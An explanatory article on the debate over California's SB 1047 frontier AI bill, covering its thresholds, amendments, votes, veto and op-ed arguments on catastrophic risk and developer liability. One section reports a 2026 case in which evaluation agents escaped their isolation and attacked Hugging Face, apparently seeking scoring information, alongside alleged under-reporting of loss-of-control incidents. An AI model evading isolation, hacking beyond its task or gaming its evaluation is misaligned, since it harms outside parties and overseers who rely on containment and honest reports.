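# The opinion-page debate over California's SB 1047 AI safety bill

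## The bill, its amendments and the veto

The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, usually called SB 1047, was a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. It dealt with frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and would have required the companies that build the largest ones to take precautions against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. Such a law would have mattered well outside California, because the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

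Much of the argument over SB 1047 took place on opinion pages, in op-eds, editorials and columns. An op-ed is a signed article by an outside contributor, who often has a stake in the question, and the publication prints it without adopting its view. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, attacked the bill in an op-ed in Fortune. An editorial is unsigned and gives the view of the publication's editorial board. The Los Angeles Times backed the bill in an editorial. A column is signed by a regular writer, so readers can compare it with the writer's earlier columns.

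Senator Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023, according to his *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), and introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, which roughly means helping to draft it and campaigning for its passage. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from his office, lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as sponsors, and Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors. Industry associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill.

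### What the final text required

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version the California Legislature sent to Newsom, applied only to "covered models". Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters using data, and its size is measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning an existing covered model, which means training it further on new data, also created a covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency was to revise the operation thresholds every year, but it could not change the dollar thresholds, which were adjusted only for inflation.

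These thresholds were high for 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence. The European Union's comparable threshold was 10^25.

The harms were high too. "Critical harm" meant one of these, if a covered model or a copy derived from it caused or "materially enabled" it:

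- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
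- "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity".

The last item is open-ended, and a court would have had to decide what it covered. The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would switch the model off, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to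 repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The bill did not require government approval to release a model. The company had to make its own assessment and send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days after release and every year after that. From January 1, 2026, an outside auditor had to check compliance every year. The company had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters, to the attorney general within 72 hours. Employees could report dangers to the state without retaliation, even if the model was below the size threshold for the bill's other requirements or the employer had broken no law.

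The attorney general would have enforced the bill's safety duties. A violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders.

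Two other provisions got less attention. One would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The other would have created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, preferably within the University of California. The CalCompute provision would have taken effect only if a later state budget funded it.

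### How the text changed

The legislature's June print and the version list in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) together show that the bill was amended ten times between March 20 and August 22. Several of these amendments changed provisions that critics opposed.

The February version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" and any model that could be expected to perform about as well. It had no dollar threshold, so as training got cheaper, a small company could have ended up with a covered model a few years later without spending anything like $100 million. This wording gave early worries about startups some basis. The June 5 print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dropped the performance test and added the cost floor.

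Under the February text, a developer also had to decide, before training, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. A developer that could was exempt from most of the other duties, but had to certify its grounds under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. By June this had become a "limited duty exemption", and the standard had become "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as short of full or practical certainty. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because, to claim the exemption, a company had to test a model that did not exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed with the point about timing and removed the exemption, but this made every covered model subject to the full set of duties. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according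 to the CalMatters transcript.

The same committee narrowed the shutdown rule, which open-source developers had read as a demand for a kill switch inside every copy of a model. It also found a weakness in the fine-tuning rule that the opinion pages mostly overlooked. The original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made it a covered model. Yet a model's behaviour can begin to shift after very little extra training. The staff compared the roughly 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, according to leaked figures, with the 200,000 or so at which OpenAI's fine-tuned models start to behave differently. They warned that the leak might be unreliable, but the ratio is about 65 million to one, so even a large error would leave a wide gap. The committee doubted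 that a developer could guarantee safety over so wide a range, and responded by letting the state revise the threshold from 2027.

The largest concessions came on August 15. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had written to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on July 23 asking for a bill that held companies responsible for catastrophes and relied less on enforcement before any harm occurred. Wiener told the Los Angeles Times, in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), that his amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the same paper that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

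Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. He advocated for the bill, but the final text matches his account on the points below. The June column follows the committee's rewrite.

| | February 7 | June | August 15 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models | No Division; nine-member board; an existing agency writes the rules | As in August |
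| Perjury | Certificates under penalty of perjury | Kept | Dropped | As in August |
| Standard of care | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | As in August |
| Suits before harm | Penalties for any violation; injunctions only after harm or imminent risk | Same | Penalties only after harm or imminent risk; simpler rule on injunctions | As in August |
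| Shutdown | All copies in "a person's" custody, control or possession | Training, the covered model, and derived copies the developer controls | Bill no longer names shutdown or deletion as a court remedy | Training, and only those models and copies the developer controls |
| Fine-tuned models | Original developer answers, however much others fine-tune | Fine-tuner takes over at 3 × 10^25 operations | $10 million minimum added | Both tests apply |

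"Reasonable care" means the precautions a sensible party would take in the circumstances. The standard was hardly new. In its analysis of the spring text, the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that California already holds people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The August text added a list of factors for a court to consider, such as the quality of the company's protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers.

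The February text restricted injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) but not penalties, while the final text restricted only penalties. Calvin explained that general California law already reserves injunctions for threats of irreparable injury, so they remained hard to obtain. Under the final text, the attorney general could still act before a catastrophe, by seeking an injunction or by seeking a penalty for a violation that posed an imminent threat.

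Read literally, the final definitions also leave a gap below the $10 million floor. A copy of a covered model that someone fine-tunes for less than that is neither a covered model nor a "covered model derivative," which looks like a drafting mistake. Harm from such a copy might still have counted against the original developer if the original model had materially enabled it.

Some amendments made the bill stricter for the industry. The February text called for outside audits only as "appropriate". The June text made them compulsory from 2028, and the final text moved that date up to 2026. The August amendments also required developers to publish the redacted protocol, to make up for the loss of the Division that would have received it.

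### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21. The Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the amendments 30–9 on August 29. Some sources give different counts. For the Assembly vote, Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg that evening, gave 41–9, and Senator Wiener's office gave 49–15. This is probably because Assembly members may add or change votes after the roll call; the later roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows 48 in favour. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the senator's office, gives 29–9 for the last Senate vote.

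The bill reached Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 29, objecting mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, without regard to how people used them. An override needed two-thirds of each house, which meant 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had won there. The November 30 deadline passed without an override. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that Newsom convened a working group on frontier models and that Wiener introduced a successor bill, SB 53, in 2025.

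### Which text each writer had

Li's op-ed appeared in Fortune on August 6, when the July 3 version of the bill was current. That version still had the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause, the "reasonable assurance" standard and penalties that did not require harm, and it had no $10 million floor for fine-tuning. It already had the $100 million threshold and a shutdown rule that the committee had narrowed in June. An objection to the perjury clause was fair at the time but out of date ten days later. The three computer scientists and one law professor who published a letter of support that same week were also defending this stricter version.

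The amended text is dated August 19, so for a few days after August 15 writers had little more than summaries to work from. Anthropic therefore withheld its verdict, saying it would review the wording as it became available.

The Los Angeles Times published its editorial supporting the bill in the second half of August, after the amendments. In the week before them, Meta's state policy manager had met members of the editorial board and told them that the bill was hard to fix. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill in a Fortune op-ed that Senator Wiener's office dates to August 28. If that date is right, he had the nearly final text, and he and Li were judging different versions of the bill, although their op-eds in Fortune seem to answer each other.

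Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, defended the bill in The Nation on August 30, the day after the last vote settled its wording. Columnists who wrote about the veto in October could compare the final text with Newsom's message.

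## Was the danger real or hypothetical?

In the spring of 2023, the best-known warnings about AI concerned the end of humanity, or something close to it. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

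Another statement, one sentence long, followed on May 30. Its signers said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center's Action Fund later sponsored SB 1047.

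The bill's supporters in 2024 rarely talked this way. In the findings that open the final bill, the California Legislature wrote of "novel threats to public safety and security", such as weapons of mass destruction and tools for cyberattacks. Wiener told NPR (2024) that developers should test for "a huge, catastrophic harm". News reports repeated the Legislature's examples. Brice (2024), in Fortune's *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, described the bill as an attempt to stop people from using AI for things like cyberattacks and biological weapons.

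### The scientists' letter

The supporters' main statement on the danger was *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, sent to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature on August 7, 2024. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology", mainly because it set up no licensing system, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly liable. Strict liability would have meant paying for a catastrophe even if they had taken every proper precaution. The professors added that AI systems that could cause a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers.

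Hinton, Bengio and Russell had all signed the extinction statement, but in their letter they wrote about attacks on critical infrastructure, dangerous weapons and "other forms of catastrophic harm", and did not use the word "extinction". They also expressed a milder version of the older worry, that the risks would get worse as companies built agents that act without human direction and as AI systems overtook people in more and more fields.

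Some investors had dismissed the risks as "science fiction scenarios". The four professors gave two answers, the first of which was their own judgment as experts. They admitted that nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or when, but said they were "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing, and that some might arrive within years. They gave no probabilities and cited no test results, so a sceptical reader had little reason to believe them beyond their credentials.

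Their other answer was that if the risks are science fiction, companies should have no problem with being accountable for them, and if the risks are real, it would be irresponsible not to prepare. This argument works well for damages, because a company whose models never cause a mass-casualty event will never have to pay for one. It works less well for the rest of the bill, because testing, record-keeping and audits cost money whether or not the danger is real, and the version current on August 7 allowed penalties for violations that had harmed nobody. A critic could accept the argument for damages and still object to everything else.

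### What the new wording gained and lost

The most obvious benefit of citing dangers such as an attack on the power grid was that more people could agree. Someone who finds talk of extinction ridiculous may still worry about such an attack, without holding any view about superintelligence.

Courts can also use a figure like $500 million to judge whether a precaution is reasonable. One traditional test, named after the judge Learned Hand, compares the precaution's cost (B) with the probability of the accident it would prevent (P) times the loss (L). A party should take the precaution if B < P × L. In *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2024) quoted a blog commenter who had applied the test to the end of the world. If the loss is everything of value on earth, P × L is infinite. If L is only $100 trillion,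 the commenter's figure for the world economy, a 10 percent chance of doom justifies precautions costing up to $10 trillion.

Rinehart agreed that this was absurd and held it against the bill. But for a loss of $500 million, with the same 10 percent, the answer is $50 million, a large sum but one that lawyers for a company spending over $100 million on training could sensibly argue about. Some of the absurdity remains, because $500 million was the bill's minimum and a real catastrophe could cost far more. Still, as the commenter conceded, nobody could sue after the end of the world, so the actual lawsuits would concern smaller events.

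The proposed remedies changed less than the description of the danger. The signers of the pause letter had wanted outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and tracking of large pools of computing power, and SB 1047 contained some version of each. But the bill did not include a pause, and its final version set a much lower standard, requiring reasonable care where the signers had wanted AI systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

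The bill's definition of critical harm did not cover AI systems gradually taking over most important decisions without breaking any law or killing anyone. Many of the people who signed the pause letter would consider such a takeover a disaster. Extinction would still have counted as a critical harm, since it involves mass casualties.

The new wording also made the bill harder to explain. Some of its provisions, such as the shutdown requirement and the clause on models that commit crimes on their own, make most sense to someone who worries about losing control of AI. Ball, an opponent of the bill, wrote in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, an email that the blog Marginal Revolution published in April 2024, that it seemed designed to satisfy a small group who see the spread of AI as an existential risk. By July, an article in Fortune (2024) observed that the debate could look at first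 glance like a fight between "doomers" and "accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Ball may well have been right about where the bill came from, but its origins have little bearing on whether a developer should test whether its model could help someone make bioweapons.

### The case that the bill was premature

The critics' argument about hypothetical harm goes roughly like this:

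1. Nobody has used an AI model to cause harm on the scale that the bill describes.
2. Lawmakers should respond to harm that has happened, or at least to solid evidence that it is coming.
3. So the bill is premature.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes a newsletter on AI, made an early version of this argument in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published the week Wiener introduced the bill. He objected that the bill applied the precautionary principle, which requires developers to show that a technology is safe before using it, and that it did so even before training. He agreed that the harms were bad, but pointed out that all of them were already illegal and that governments spent a lot of money policing them. He noted that safety advocates had issued similar warnings about GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

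Ball backed this up with a demonstration. Playing a hacker with poor English, he told GPT-4 that he ran the computer systems at a wastewater plant and needed all employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote an email asking them to do so, and a real hacker would only have needed to add a malicious link and fake the sender's address. Ball asked how any developer could "reasonably exclude" this kind of help, as the February text required, for a model it had not yet trained.

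That was a good objection to the February standard, which the legislature later dropped, but it is a weaker objection to the bill's idea of danger. The definition that Ball quoted covered only harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". It would not cover a phishing email, because anyone who writes decent English can produce one without a model.

His April email contained the phrase that people remembered, "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He was referring to a model that commits crimes by itself and causes "tens of millions in damage", and to model weights, or parameters, that "escape" from a data center. His damage figure was too low, since the text he had quoted in February set the threshold at $500 million. He had the wording about escape right, and the final bill still lists the escape of weights among the incidents that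 a developer must report.

On August 27, after the last amendments, eight business and policy groups asked Newsom for a veto. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), they called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" and wrote that there were no real-world examples of third parties misusing these models to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill also covered cyberattacks that cause huge damage without killing anyone, and harm that models do without a human misusing them. The groups also cited a study that concluded that large language models can't acquire new skills independently and therefore pose no existential threat. But a model wouldn't need to acquire new skills to help a terrorist if it could already provide enough information about pathogens.

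The groups then contrasted these theoretical harms with damage to California's economy that was "all too real". The bill had not taken effect, so the economic damage was also a prediction. It may have been better founded, but the groups needed to argue for that instead of just calling one harm theoretical and the other real.

Steven Greenhut, a columnist who disclosed that he worked for R Street, quoted the coalition's letter in Reason's *California Lawmakers Think They Can Outsmart AI*. He compared the lawmakers' fears to the film *The Terminator* and wrote of a "fictional catastrophe". He mainly argued that few legislators understand AI, so they should not expect to prevent harms that nobody has foreseen. The bill, however, mostly left it to developers to foresee harms. It's also unclear how Greenhut could be so confident that the catastrophe was fictional if AI is as hard to understand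 as he said.

Greenhut also quoted Rinehart, who had written that the whole bill assumed advanced models would pose a threat, an assumption that "remains highly contested". The bill didn't quite assume this. It required each developer to find out whether its model was dangerous, and expert disagreement about that seems like a reason to check. Rinehart's better objection was that the safety protocols themselves lacked expert consensus and that nobody had fully worked them out. If nobody knows which tests are any good, a legal duty to test may produce a lot of documents without making models much safer.

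Ball held to his position after the August amendments, but he now argued it more carefully. He granted that if models were about to become that dangerous, something like SB 1047 would be among the mildest possible responses. In 2024, he didn't think they were. He wanted policy to respond to known facts, and he considered Hinton's opinion evidence, but not nearly enough to justify the bill's drawbacks. He said new evidence would change his mind. This is the strongest form of premise 2, because Ball accepted acting before a disaster and asked only for better evidence than supporters had offered. Newsom later appealed to evidence too, in his veto message.

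### Waiting for the first disaster

Supporters could hardly deny premise 1, since Wiener himself told NPR that the bill was about models "that don't even exist today but will very soon". They disputed premise 2 instead.

For some harms, waiting for an actual case means accepting at least one, and a single biological weapon attack could kill a very large number of people. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had made this point when the center released the extinction statement, noting that most people had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. After the veto, Nathan Calvin of the center's Action Fund called it a "dangerous gamble" in a press release on the California State Senate website, because catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly".

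In Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, Kagan, a defender of the bill, agreed with Ball that the harms were already illegal but said that this would not stop a terrorist organisation. Criminal law works by threatening punishment afterwards, and that threat does not deter everyone, which leaves a case for getting developers to make attacks harder to carry out.

None of this shows that the danger was likely. Without an estimate of likelihood, the same reasoning would support precautions against any disaster someone can imagine. Bengio and colleagues tried to strengthen the argument by comparing AI with aircraft and drugs, which careful work by industry and government has made very safe. The comparison is a good argument for testing before release, but US lawmakers didn't require safety tests for new drugs until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about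 a hundred people.

A better reply to Ball is that SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence he wanted about what these models can do. The companies that build the models are in the best position to have that evidence, and the bill's rules on testing, record-keeping and incident reports would have made some of it known. Someone who was unsure about the danger, as Ball said he was, had a reason to want at least those parts of the bill. He could still have objected to the rest, and to giving the job to California.

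### Present harms first

Critics, including some in Congress, also complained that the bill focused on hypothetical disasters and neglected harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people).

This describes the bill accurately. A hiring program that rejects qualified applicants because of their race does not cause a "critical harm" under the bill, and neither does a fake nude photograph, however badly it hurts the person in it. Neither is severe enough to fall under the definition's catch-all category.

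It is less clear why this counts against the bill. Vetoing SB 1047 would not protect anyone from deepfakes, and the legislature can pass more than one AI bill in a year. Other opponents of the bill, the R Street Institute and its allies, pointed out that the legislature had "advanced a number of bills" to hold people who misuse AI directly responsible.

A more serious version of the complaint is that legislators, staff and journalists have limited time, and a dramatic bill about bioweapons may use up time that would otherwise go to duller and more certain problems. This could be true, but to show it, critics would need to point to a particular bill on discrimination or deepfakes that failed because of SB 1047, rather than to gaps in SB 1047. The people warning about catastrophe also didn't treat other harms as a competing concern. The signers of the pause letter worried about propaganda and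 lost jobs in the same paragraph as loss of control, and the Center for AI Safety said in a press release that it was crucial to address the harm AI was already doing.

The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the coalition's letter, although both used the idea of hypothetical harm. People who put discrimination and deepfakes first generally want more regulation of AI companies, whereas the coalition wanted the law to target users who cause harm rather than model developers.

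### The Hugging Face break-in

Calling a danger "hypothetical" can obscure a lot, as a case from July 2026 shows. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be after information about how the evaluation was scored.

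Would this have been a critical harm under SB 1047? Almost certainly not. The item on cyberattacks covers only critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy or public health in the state, and a website for sharing models probably doesn't qualify. The item on crimes by models that act with limited human oversight fits much better. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state doing the same thing would likely have broken federal computer-crime law. (The bill refers to California's Penal Code, which also prohibits unauthorised access to computers.)

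But the reported harm fell far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models and gave no dollar figure. It later said that the attackers had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

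This case does not contradict the coalition's claim about mass casualties, but it weakens Ball's "science fiction" line. In April 2024, one of his two examples of science fiction was models committing what would be crimes without anyone telling them to, and a little over two years later that had happened. The circumstances were unusual, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained, and had told them to hack, though not to hack another company.

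SB 1047 might still have mattered here because of its reporting rule. The bill's final text defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through, among other things, a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls. The rule had no exception for evaluations, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in if it met this definition and the models were above the bill's size thresholds. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in did not raise the risk of anything as bad as a critical harm.

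California's 2025 law did not require a report. According to KQED, it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. Amendments had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The legislature thus partly adopted premise 2, which is an odd choice for reporting rules because near misses are some of the best evidence about whether a disaster is coming.

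There may have been many near misses. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to Xinhua, he alleged that the company had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If he is right, people who were waiting for evidence before supporting regulation didn't know about roughly two-thirds of the incidents.

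The lawsuit also gives some support to Ball's view that existing law already covered these harms. Bonta did not need SB 1047 because he could sue under California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He argued that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But he sued four months after the attack and has not yet won. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

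## Who should answer when a model is misused?

The 2024 debate was mostly about whether courts should make the company that built a model pay when a stranger uses it to commit a crime. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, described this as a choice between blaming the AI and blaming the person who used it, according to an August 2024 article in the Columbia Journalism Review. The break-in at Hugging Face was a different case, because OpenAI's agents did it during the company's own test and no outsider had misused them.

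A person who attacks a power grid is responsible for the damage whatever anyone else did, but courts can also hold a company responsible if it carelessly made the attack easy. "Blaming the AI" has to mean blaming its developer, because a model has no money and nobody can sue it. So the disagreement was about when the developer should be liable as well as the attacker.

### What the law already required

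Most lawsuits over accidents are for negligence. The injured person has to prove that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, that the defendant failed to do so, and that this failure caused an injury that led to a loss. Reasonable care does not require preventing every accident.

A company has to guard against the kinds of harm that a sensible company would foresee, but not against freak events. Foreseeability matters even more when a company's carelessness lets a criminal harm someone. Courts often excuse the company if the crime was a surprise, but not if it was the kind of crime the company should have guarded against. For example, a hotel that leaves its master keys on the front desk is partly to blame if a burglar uses them.

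Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable for harm without having been careless. Courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to manufacturers of defective products. They have only begun to decide when an AI model counts as a product.

Developers could already be sued for negligence in 2024. SB 1047 would have listed precautions they had to take in advance, whereas negligence law mostly leaves a jury to decide afterwards which precautions were needed. The final text would also have let the attorney general sue for damages and penalties, voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, and required courts to look past corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid liability. The bill would have given victims no new right to sue, but it could still have helped them, because California courts can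 presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

### Three claims that critics ran together

Opponents often wrote as if the bill imposed strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for any misuse of its model. Eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, told Newsom in August 2024 that it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Even after the veto, *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, described developers as "responsible to ensure" that their models would not cause critical harms.

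The final text was milder than that. Most of its safety duties required developers to take reasonable care. A developer that had tested its model sensibly and installed sensible safeguards would have had a good defence if a terrorist still got around them.

The bill's ban on releasing a model that carried "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm fits this description less well, because it did not mention care. On a literal reading, a developer that tested carefully but missed the danger could have broken the ban. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer could have known, but the bill neither settled this nor defined "unreasonable risk".

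Critics also complained that developers had to certify their models as safe in advance, but certification was optional. Under the California Legislature's first text, a developer that could not certify a model could still train it if it put the required safeguards in place and no unreasonable risk remained. The complaint was most accurate in February, when the "reasonably exclude" certificate also had to allow for a margin of safety and for later modifications.

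By August, the bill required the company to state each year whether it had complied. The statement had to include the company's own assessment of the risk that its safety protocol would not be enough, which suggests it was not meant as a guarantee. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that no one would ever have to "prove" anything.

Fei-Fei Li and others objected that nobody can predict every use of a model. That is a good objection to making developers certify that a model is safe, but a weak one to making them take reasonable care, because that duty covers only what a sensible developer would foresee.

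### Could a developer go to jail for a mistake?

Two days before the veto, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a long rebuttal of such claims, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). It first addressed how confident developers had to be that a model was safe. Opponents had written that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could lead to catastrophe, and a group of Caltech researchers had called this "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed that it would be impossible, but when the Caltech letter came out, the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty.

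According to Brookings, the misreading probably helped persuade the legislature to switch to "reasonable care". The new standard was likely less demanding, but also more predictable, because courts have applied it for centuries.

The dispute over perjury was more heated. The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". As Brookings pointed out, perjury in California means deliberately stating something you know is false, so neither a wrong prediction about a model nor harm the model later causes is perjury. Prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win, because it's hard to prove what someone knew.

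The spring version of the bill also had some protection for honest mistakes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a developer that mistakenly certified a model in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. This would have been of little use to a company that found its error a year after release, though an officer who had certified the model honestly would still not have committed perjury.

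Y Combinator's claim was false, but critics had better arguments. The February version of the bill contained the phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility", a much harsher standard than the one Brookings defended. A threat of perjury can also do damage without a conviction. If a chief technology officer signs the certificate after an engineer has emailed doubts about the tests, and a disaster follows, a prosecutor has an email suggesting that the officer knew. Brookings itself mentioned the worry about an ambitious prosecutor, and a cautious officer might well put off signing.

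Dropping the perjury clause in August removed the criminal threat, but developers still could not be sure what reasonable care required. Courts have applied that standard for centuries, but almost never to the training of AI models. Rinehart complained that experts had not agreed on safety protocols. Lofgren made a similar complaint, according to Communications of the ACM, noting that the federal standards agency had not finished its testing procedures. Honest experts could disagree about whether a set of tests was good enough, and the company would learn the answer only from a court.

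This is probably the critics' best answer to Brookings, but it also applies to negligence law, which leaves developers with the same uncertainty and less guidance. In an op-ed for the Los Angeles Times (2024), Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, proposed that companies state what they consider reasonable care and that the government hold them to it.

Brookings also made a mistake when it wrote that, after the August amendments, the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The final text set such a condition only for penalties, not injunctions, and any harm to people or property was enough to meet it.

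### Ng's case for regulating applications

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online education company Coursera and helps run an AI investment fund, thought the legislature was regulating the wrong thing. TIME published his op-ed, *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), on August 29, the day after the Assembly vote, so he was judging the bill's final wording.

Ng argued that legislators should regulate the applications of AI because it is a general-purpose technology. It can be part of a medical device, a social media feed, a chatbot or a political deepfake. The company that supplies it does not decide which, and cannot guarantee that nobody will ever misuse it. The specific benefits and harms almost always appear when someone applies the technology to a particular task.

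Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor. Making the motor's manufacturer liable for bombs would put it in an impossible position, because it can't ensure that nobody builds one. He thought a computer maker would be in the same position if it were liable for a customer who hacks into a bank, as would a pencil maker if it were liable for a customer who writes something illegal.

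Ng did want some regulation. He praised the Federal Trade Commission's action against fake product reviews and the Defiance Act, a bill on sexual deepfakes that the US Senate had passed in July. He also wanted governments to fund research into harms that nobody had identified yet, and then target the harmful applications that researchers found.

In the rest of the op-ed, Ng wrote that developers found the bill ambiguous and would need "armies of lawyers" to comply, a burden that would be greatest for open-source projects. He accused some companies that sell closed models of lobbying for rules to hold back their free competitors. He admitted that dropping the perjury clause and adding dollar thresholds had made the bill "less bad".

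Ng's main point is right about most uses of AI. For example, people who understand dialysis machines should write the rules for AI in those machines. But the motor manufacturer in his example is in an impossible position only under strict liability. Real motor manufacturers already owe a duty of reasonable care and seem able to meet it.

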